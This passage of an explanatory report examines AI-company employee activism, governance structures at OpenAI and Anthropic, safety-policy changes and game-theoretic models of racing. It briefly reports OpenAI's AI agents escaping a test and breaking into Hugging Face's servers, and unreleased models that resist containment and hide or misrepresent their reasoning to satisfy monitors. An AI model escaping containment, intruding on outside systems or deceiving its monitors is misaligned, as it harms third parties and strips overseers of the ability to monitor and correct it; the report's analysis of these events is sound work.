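Some changes followed, but they had other possible causes. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI had a more direct reason for this commitment. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, published a detailed report on the incident in late August. Shortly before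 Coxon resigned, Anthropic had said that it was taking action to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Hugging Face investigation led to a dispute over how closely employees may work with outside evaluators. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can still detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang co-led the preparation of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

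OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It didn't say what each of them had done. Employers often keep such details private, and here the details might be sensitive too.

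The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, but the company was still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. They also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and had kept managers informed. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about the work, and Balesni understood that senior people supported it.

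An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked OpenAI to remove it, but the company's IT staff failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a leak to the news site The Information, and said nobody had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

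Both sides seem to agree that Korbak and Balesni communicated with outside organisations, but they disagree about whether the rules allowed it. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the rules were changing as they worked. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the policies in force that summer, the messages, and what managers had approved. The researchers may have acted in good faith and still broken a rule. Balesni went further than the letter, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

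OpenAI's concern was reasonable if its account is right, because a company can't give outside evaluators deep access unless it trusts its own staff to respect the limits. But if the researchers are right, employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for contacts that were part of their work. Either way, colleagues who can't see the evidence may become more careful about talking to outsiders.

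Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion with outside safety researchers under clear written rules. The last request should take little effort to meet, and it would help OpenAI even if its account of the dismissals is correct, since employees would find it easier to follow the policies. The right-to-warn letter had made a related request in 2024, for an agreed way for employees to reach an independent organisation. OpenAI defended the dismissals in its reply on 9 October.

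The case also suggests that scarce skills protect an employee only if managers would rather tolerate what they object to than lose the employee's work. These employees were specialists in a small field, and Korbak had helped to find out why some of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI evidently decided that it could do without them.

### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

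In November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely (Mills 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). The report drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in some tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

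These people had no common demand. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Many of the arguments were about a third option, keeping the most capable models for internal use. Several employees felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these opinions are, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But anonymity protected the sources from being fired, and they could describe systems the public had never seen.

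OpenAI and Anthropic both said they might slow down. An OpenAI spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could delay releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe.

Employees could also have less leverage if a company used its best model only internally. The public couldn't boycott the model and outside researchers couldn't test it, so employees would have fewer outside allies and would be almost the only people able to raise an alarm. But the company would give up revenue by not selling the model, so managers would have a strong incentive to fix whatever made employees object.

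### Why success is hard to attribute

A company that does what protesters demand may have done so anyway. Suppose a company has a 60 per cent chance of dropping a contract without a protest and a 90 per cent chance with one. Out of 100 such companies that face protests, 90 drop the contract, but 60 of them would have done so regardless, so the protests made the difference in only 30 of the 90 apparent successes.

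In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, but it is unclear how much its employees influenced the decision. Google said it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles, which employees had helped to bring about, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. If the missing certifications were decisive, Google would have withdrawn even without the principles.

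The evidence that employees had influence is stronger for Maven. The leaked emails suggest that Google's managers expected the work to grow, so they probably wouldn't have ended it that summer without the protest. The managers' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a company might want to present a concession to its employees as a principled decision, or a business decision as a concession.

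Counting open letters and resignations can also understate employees' influence. Google's weapons pledge may have discouraged its managers from proposing certain projects between 2018 and 2025, so that nobody had to protest against them. Belfield includes private discussions with decision-makers among the methods of activism, and successes of that kind rarely become public. Private efforts that failed are missing from the count too.

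| Case | Demand | People involved | Main leverage | Response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build technology for war | 3,000 to 4,000 signatories, about a dozen resignations | Scarce skills, publicity | Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI weapons | Pledge removed after six years and eight months |
| Right to warn, 2024 | Freedom to report risks | 13 signatories | Publicity, famous supporters | OpenAI pointed to its hotline, and Anthropic relaxed past promises of silence | No company adopted all four commitments in response |
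| Anthropic's refusal, 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | The company's leaders | Control of the model | The Pentagon removed Claude and found other suppliers | Anthropic has kept its limits, and the case continues |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | The same limits at Google and OpenAI | Nearly 1,000 signatories | Unity between companies, then customer boycotts | OpenAI signed, apologised and promised to renegotiate | Joint refusal collapsed within hours of the end of Anthropic's talks |
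| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Don't sign | About 1,000 signatories | Weak | Google signed | No concession |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | None that one company could easily meet | One person | Publicity, unvested shares given up | A senior colleague agreed in public | No change clearly due to it |
| Dismissed OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Outside auditors, monitorable models, clear rules | Three people | Expertise, publicity | OpenAI defended the dismissals | Too early to judge |
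| Doubts about release, 2026 | Divided: fix the models, keep them internal or stop training | More than two dozen sources | Inside knowledge, anonymity | Both companies said they might slow down | Too early to judge |

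## Can a company founded on a mission hold to it under commercial pressure?

Employees can object to a project, but managers decide whether it goes ahead. Some AI founders tried to bind future managers by writing the company's purpose into its legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most elaborate of these structures, and both have faced pressure from staff, investors and competitors.

### Legal devices for protecting a mission

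In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Shareholders who want more profit can replace directors who stand in the way.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit appoints the company's directors instead. Investors can then own most of the shares and still have no say in who runs the company. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors usually choose their own successors. State attorneys general supervise charities and can intervene if the directors neglect the charity's purpose.

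OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. But the cap gave nobody any power over decisions, and until the payout reached $1 billion, that investor had the same reasons to want profit as any other investor.

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.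 Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner.

However, the law lets directors decide how to strike the balance. Only shareholders can sue them for getting it wrong, and in a listed Delaware company they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by the company's decisions can't sue under this law.

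Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

| Device | What it controls | Who can overrule or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Who sits on the company's board | Attorneys general and courts. Staff and investors can also threaten to leave |
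| Profit cap | How much investors can earn | The company and its investors, by agreeing new terms |
| Public benefit corporation | What directors must consider | Whoever elects the directors, and shareholders who sue |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills four of Anthropic's seven board seats | By one reading of the company's filing, founders and employees acting together |

### OpenAI's board against its staff

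OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations, far too little to train the largest models. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to take investors' money. It told investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and investors almost no details. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

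Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, and to match their pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

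The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. If the company had collapsed, those shares might have become worthless. Because of Microsoft's offer, the employees also risked little by threatening to leave.

But employees could have signed for reasons other than money. Many admired Altman, and the board hadn't explained what he had done. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Someone who had joined OpenAI because of its mission could reasonably have thought the board was about to ruin the company. We can't tell how many would have signed if they had owned no shares.

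Nobody disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. But if the directors had refused to resign, they would have controlled a company with few employees, while its former staff built similar models at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. This was probably the most effective staff campaign in the history of AI, and it defeated the board that was supposed to protect the mission. Employees had the leverage that Belfield describes, and most of them, unusually, wanted the same thing as the investors.

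In March 2024 a law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their authority when they removed Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. He then rejoined the board. In May, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at that point. It disbanded the team less than a year after making the promise.

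### OpenAI's restructuring

Investors then pressed OpenAI to change its structure. Those who bought $6.6 billion of shares in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert to a more conventional company within two years. A later funding round led by SoftBank could shrink from $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't convert by the end of 2025.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. Former employees and others objected, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Altman still wanted to remove the profit cap, which OpenAI had promised when it had few competitors. He said the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

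OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. McKay's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* describes investors' returns as unlimited. According to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, the foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held 27 per cent.

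The foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it alone can appoint the company's directors, a condition listed in Delaware News (2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that on safety and security, those directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The foundation also keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. On paper, these rules are stricter than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation, where directors weigh safety against profit.

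The foundation's oversight of OpenAI is weaker in practice for two reasons. When the restructuring took effect, the same people held nearly all the seats on both boards, so foundation directors who overruled the company's board would mostly have been overruling themselves. The foundation also gains from OpenAI's commercial success. If the company's value halved, the foundation would lose about $65 billion that it could have spent on medical research and its other causes.

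OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company in 2025 because two state attorneys general could object to the restructuring. Employees had shown in 2023 that they could overrule the board, and investors were willing to withhold billions of dollars. OpenAI might have stayed committed to its mission without the attorneys general, but its original plan would have removed the mission's main legal protection.

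### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to create an ethics board and not to use the technology for military purposes. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for the protection of a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to this.

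DeepMind had little bargaining power with Google. It lost £477 million in 2019, and nearly all its revenue came from other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, which wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and probably most of the staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. He can still pursue AGI and scientific research, but within a company that needs AI products to defend its search business.

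### Who controls Anthropic

Trustees and founders share control of Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first choose one of five directors, rising to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust now elects four of seven. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, introduced a special share for the seven co-founders that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three seats.

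Public investors therefore can't force a change of direction, even if they all agree. Neither can Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that their shares carry no general votes. They could exert pressure in other ways, because both have contracts to supply Anthropic with computing power and Google has promised it further financing on certain conditions. Zinner found no sign that any supplier has done so.

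Anthropic's founders have an unusual mix of motives. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the gifts. The founders would keep their special share, which lapses only after their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. If they can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

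The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors, who could dismiss the chief executive, but they haven't always used this power fully. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that a director chosen by the trust resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in October. The trust then had three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

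If the trust's directors ever dismissed Dario Amodei, the result might resemble the OpenAI crisis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff formal power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. This would protect the company from a reckless board but also weaken a careful one. The trust would have most influence after enough founders had left, though Mowshowitz thinks its members look better qualified to judge corporate governance than AI safety. In October they included a former central banker, a physicist, the head of a national security think tank and the head of a global health charity.

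### The money Anthropic has to find

Because outside shareholders can't outvote the founders and the trust, the strongest commercial pressure on Anthropic comes from its own spending plans. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing power rented at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge that used no cash.

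Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. About $71 billion of the spending falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate.

Anthropic could still afford a short pause. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and by Zinner's account its November share sales brought in about $117 billion more. If revenue would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a quarter and a six-month pause kept it flat, the company would lose about $11 billion, roughly 4 per cent of those funds. It would probably worry more about customers moving to a rival and staying there. But it couldn't stop growing for several years and still pay for everything it has ordered, so each new commitment makes it harder to slow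 down permanently.

These contracts make caution riskier for executives, although a company can still slow its growth by renegotiating them or reselling computing power. In 2021 a delay would have disappointed a few investors, many of whom had bought shares because they cared about safety. A delay now could leave Anthropic paying for data centres it doesn't need.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to have specific safeguards ready before its models gained certain dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI likely to cause an imminent catastrophe.

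In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception, under which it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if five developers each used it to remove their safeguards, none would have any left.

The policy did affect some releases. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with extra protections. But days earlier, it had narrowed the required security standard to exclude some attacks by company insiders.

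Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. It would still consider delaying development, but mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant. The company gave several reasons:

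- Tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold.
- Governments had done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped in 2023.
- One company can't meet the strictest security standards without government help.
- If careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace.

Critics replied that the promise was valuable because it would apply when stopping was expensive. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so it is hard to accept as a new reason for abandoning the commitment. Chris Painter of the independent evaluator METR welcomed the greater openness about risk but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without anyone raising the alarm.

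The change partly made the policy more honest. A promise that executives no longer expected to keep could have misled governments and employees, and the new version makes clear that they shouldn't rely on it. But Anthropic's caution now depends more on its leaders' judgement at the time. The legal structure didn't prevent this, since the board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees may have agreed with the change.

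Anthropic has made large sacrifices for its principles in other cases, such as when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and it later chose to delay a training run. But Mowshowitz concludes from its share filing that it doesn't intend to slow frontier AI development on its own for long. He also thinks the filing understates both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has reason to reassure investors, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose could lead some of them to value the stock less.

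### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders also hoped to change other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would show that a responsible practice was possible, and rivals would copy it because they compete with Anthropic for staff, customers and public reputation. Rivals could also use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

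Amodei writes that many candidates join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

This could work well for cheap practices. Suppose a rival loses 10 researchers a year because it has no published safety policy, and each was worth $2 million more to it than the next-best candidate. It would gain from any policy that wins them back for less than $20 million, and writing a document costs far less. Pausing a training run for six months could cost billions, so no plausible number of lost recruits would justify it.

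Amodei doesn't say which practices spread like this, so outsiders can't check the account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. A rival could also copy the message without the practices, since the message alone was enough to attract workers in the hiring experiments.

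The spread of safety frameworks is the best independent evidence. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. All three linked safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Staff at the three companies know each other and move between them, so competition for talent may well have helped the frameworks spread.

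But governments were pressing for the same thing. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by a meeting in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft. The timing suggests the deadline mattered more to these companies than recruitment did. METR had also been promoting the idea to several developers, so some of them might have adopted it without Anthropic's example.

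Weaker standards can spread too. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, six months after Anthropic had added a similar exception. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which published a report the following month. The criticism may have prompted the report, but the model was already on sale by then.

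This evidence supports a limited version of Amodei's theory. Companies have copied testing and reporting, which cost little compared with training a model. There is much less evidence that they copy restraint that would let a rival get ahead. Anthropic weakened the most demanding part of its own policy.

### Does a careful company speed up the field?

Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, though being ahead also accelerates the field. Nobody has measured either effect, but if Anthropic's example reduced the chance of a disaster from 10 to 7 per cent, and the extra competition added 4 points by leaving too little time for safety research, the overall chance would rise to 11 per cent. The world would be worse off even though every practice that Anthropic spread was useful.

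Anthropic tried at first to limit its effect on the pace of AI. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for research, releasing it in 2023 after others had narrowed the gap. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's executives hurried to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the race before it had sold anything. It has since stopped holding back in this way and released models that beat its rivals' on many tests.

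Part of this acceleration would have happened anyway, because without Anthropic many of its researchers would probably have worked on similar models at OpenAI or Google. But a separate company attracted new investment and gave the others one more competitor. Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, despite mistakes.

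Mowshowitz replies that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, so it is not worth drawing rivals into both races. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals without being in first place. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence. But as Mowshowitz reads it, the share filing puts AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei's essay, published a month later, calls for a legal speed limit to prevent that process from running fully by itself.

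## Can shared values slow a race between companies?

The leaders of an AI company may believe that fast development is dangerous and still develop AI fast, because they expect a rival to do it anyway. If the rival's leaders share that fear, both companies might prefer to slow down together. But each would have to believe that the other would slow down too.

### A race in which caution costs time

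Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with skill 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with skill 0.4 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.3.

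The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

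$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's skill. The table applies all three formulas to the case where μ is 1, which means the most skilled team possible could take every precaution and still tie with an unskilled team that took none.

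| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no skill is known | If each knows its own | If everyone's is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |

The percentages depend on an abstract model, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. More teams usually mean more risk, and less enmity always means less. (There is an exception for teams that know only their own skill. If skill matters much more than shortcuts, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because a weak team that took risks is less likely to win.)

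The race is more dangerous when teams know something about their own or their rivals' skill than when they know nothing about either. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take shortcuts, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 if its enmity is 1, and 0.4 if its enmity is 0.5.

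Shared values affect this race mainly by reducing enmity, because teams that want the same things from AI lose less when another team wins. But a shared fear of disaster isn't enough, since all the teams in the model want to avoid disaster and still take risks.

Fear of AI can even make rival companies more hostile to each other. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping would be a bad bet if AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60 per cent when anyone else does. But a rival's leaders may believe the same about their own company. Two such companies would race harder because they care about safety, each hoping to keep the technology away from the other.

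### When competitors cooperate

In the model, the teams race only once and can't make agreements. Real companies release new AI models every few months and repeatedly compete with the same rivals, which gives them more chances to cooperate.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe safety as a collective action problem. Companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. Drug companies also benefit from being first, yet they don't usually compete by neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, developers struggle to measure it themselves, and much of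 the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- The benefits are large if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that takes advantage of the others' caution doesn't gain much.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

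Companies are more likely to keep an agreement if they deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that breaks it will have to face the others' response later. Very rapid progress weakens this deterrent. If one new model could put a company far ahead, the others might never get the chance to respond. Vague agreements are also hard to enforce, since nobody can tell whether a rival has broken them.

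Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their intentions and conduct. This need not conflict with the race model's finding that information adds risk, because that finding is about information on how capable each team is. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company maintains its safeguards without revealing how good its next model will be.

In 2018 OpenAI made an unusual promise to limit racing by agreeing to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. In the race model, this would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, and a company that distrusts its competitors can always decide they aren't.

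### A race between two companies

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how much difference values can make. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go fast or slow. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 90 per cent of the time. The chance of a disaster is 20 per cent if the winner goes fast and 5 per cent if it goes slow. Each company counts a disaster as a loss of D, whoever causes it, and the winner gets the prize even if a disaster happens.

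If only one company goes fast, the chance of a disaster is 18.5 per cent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5). One company's expected result is therefore:

| | The rival goes slow | The rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| The company goes slow | 50 − 0.05D | 10 − 0.185D |
| The company goes fast | 90 − 0.185D | 50 − 0.2D |

Suppose the rival goes slow. By going fast, the company gains 40 in expected prize money and adds 13.5 percentage points to the risk. It will hold back only if 0.135D is more than 40, that is, if D is above about 296.

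If the rival goes fast, the company gives up 40 by going slow and cuts the risk by only 1.5 points, because the rival will probably win. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if 0.015D is more than 40, so D must be above about 2,667.

Below 296, each company goes fast whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to go slow would not help, because each company would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

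Between 296 and 2,667, each company goes slow if it expects the other to, and otherwise goes fast. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Above 2,667, each company goes slow even if the other doesn't.

A company that counted only its owners' losses might have a fairly low D, because the owners can't lose more than the company is worth. D is higher if its leaders also care about everyone else a disaster would hurt. Raising D from 200 to 1,000 doesn't make either company slow down alone, but it removes their conflict of interest. Each company now wants to keep the agreement if it is confident enough that the other will.

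How much confidence it needs depends on D. If p is the probability that the rival goes slow, the company should go slow when

$$p > \frac{40 - 0.015D}{0.12D}$$

This is 71 per cent if D is 400, 21 per cent if D is 1,000 and 4 per cent if D is 2,000. The companies therefore need less trust in each other when both fear a disaster more.

However, one unconcerned company can cancel out the effect of another's values. If one company's D is 200, it will go fast, and a rival that knows this will go fast too, even if its own D is 1,000.

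Two companies that care equally about a disaster can still choose different speeds if they disagree about how likely it is. For example, a company might have a D of 1,000 but think that going fast carries an 8 per cent chance of disaster instead of 20. It would agree to a joint slowdown only if its D were above about 1,481, so it would go fast.

### The July statement

In July 2026, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* described something close to a stag hunt. Its signatories thought that industry, governments and society might need more time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They wanted the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

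The signatories included people with real power over research. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause now.

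John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In the example, suppose D is 1,000 for both companies, but each sees only a 10 per cent chance that the other would slow down. Both go fast, although both would rather go slow together. If a joint statement raises each company's estimate to 30 per cent, both slow down, even though nobody's values have changed. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

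But signing required little, so it was weak evidence of how large anyone's D was. Someone who would never slow down voluntarily could still sign in the hope that a government scheme would hold back competitors. The statement also wasn't purely a staff campaign, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

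Altman also said that OpenAI had paused its own model training that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The pause shows that a frontier company will sometimes stop alone right after an accident. It is weaker evidence about what a company will do before one, because an accident also gives it commercial and legal reasons to stop.

### The September endorsements

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to limit the pace together, and the US to seek an agreement with China.

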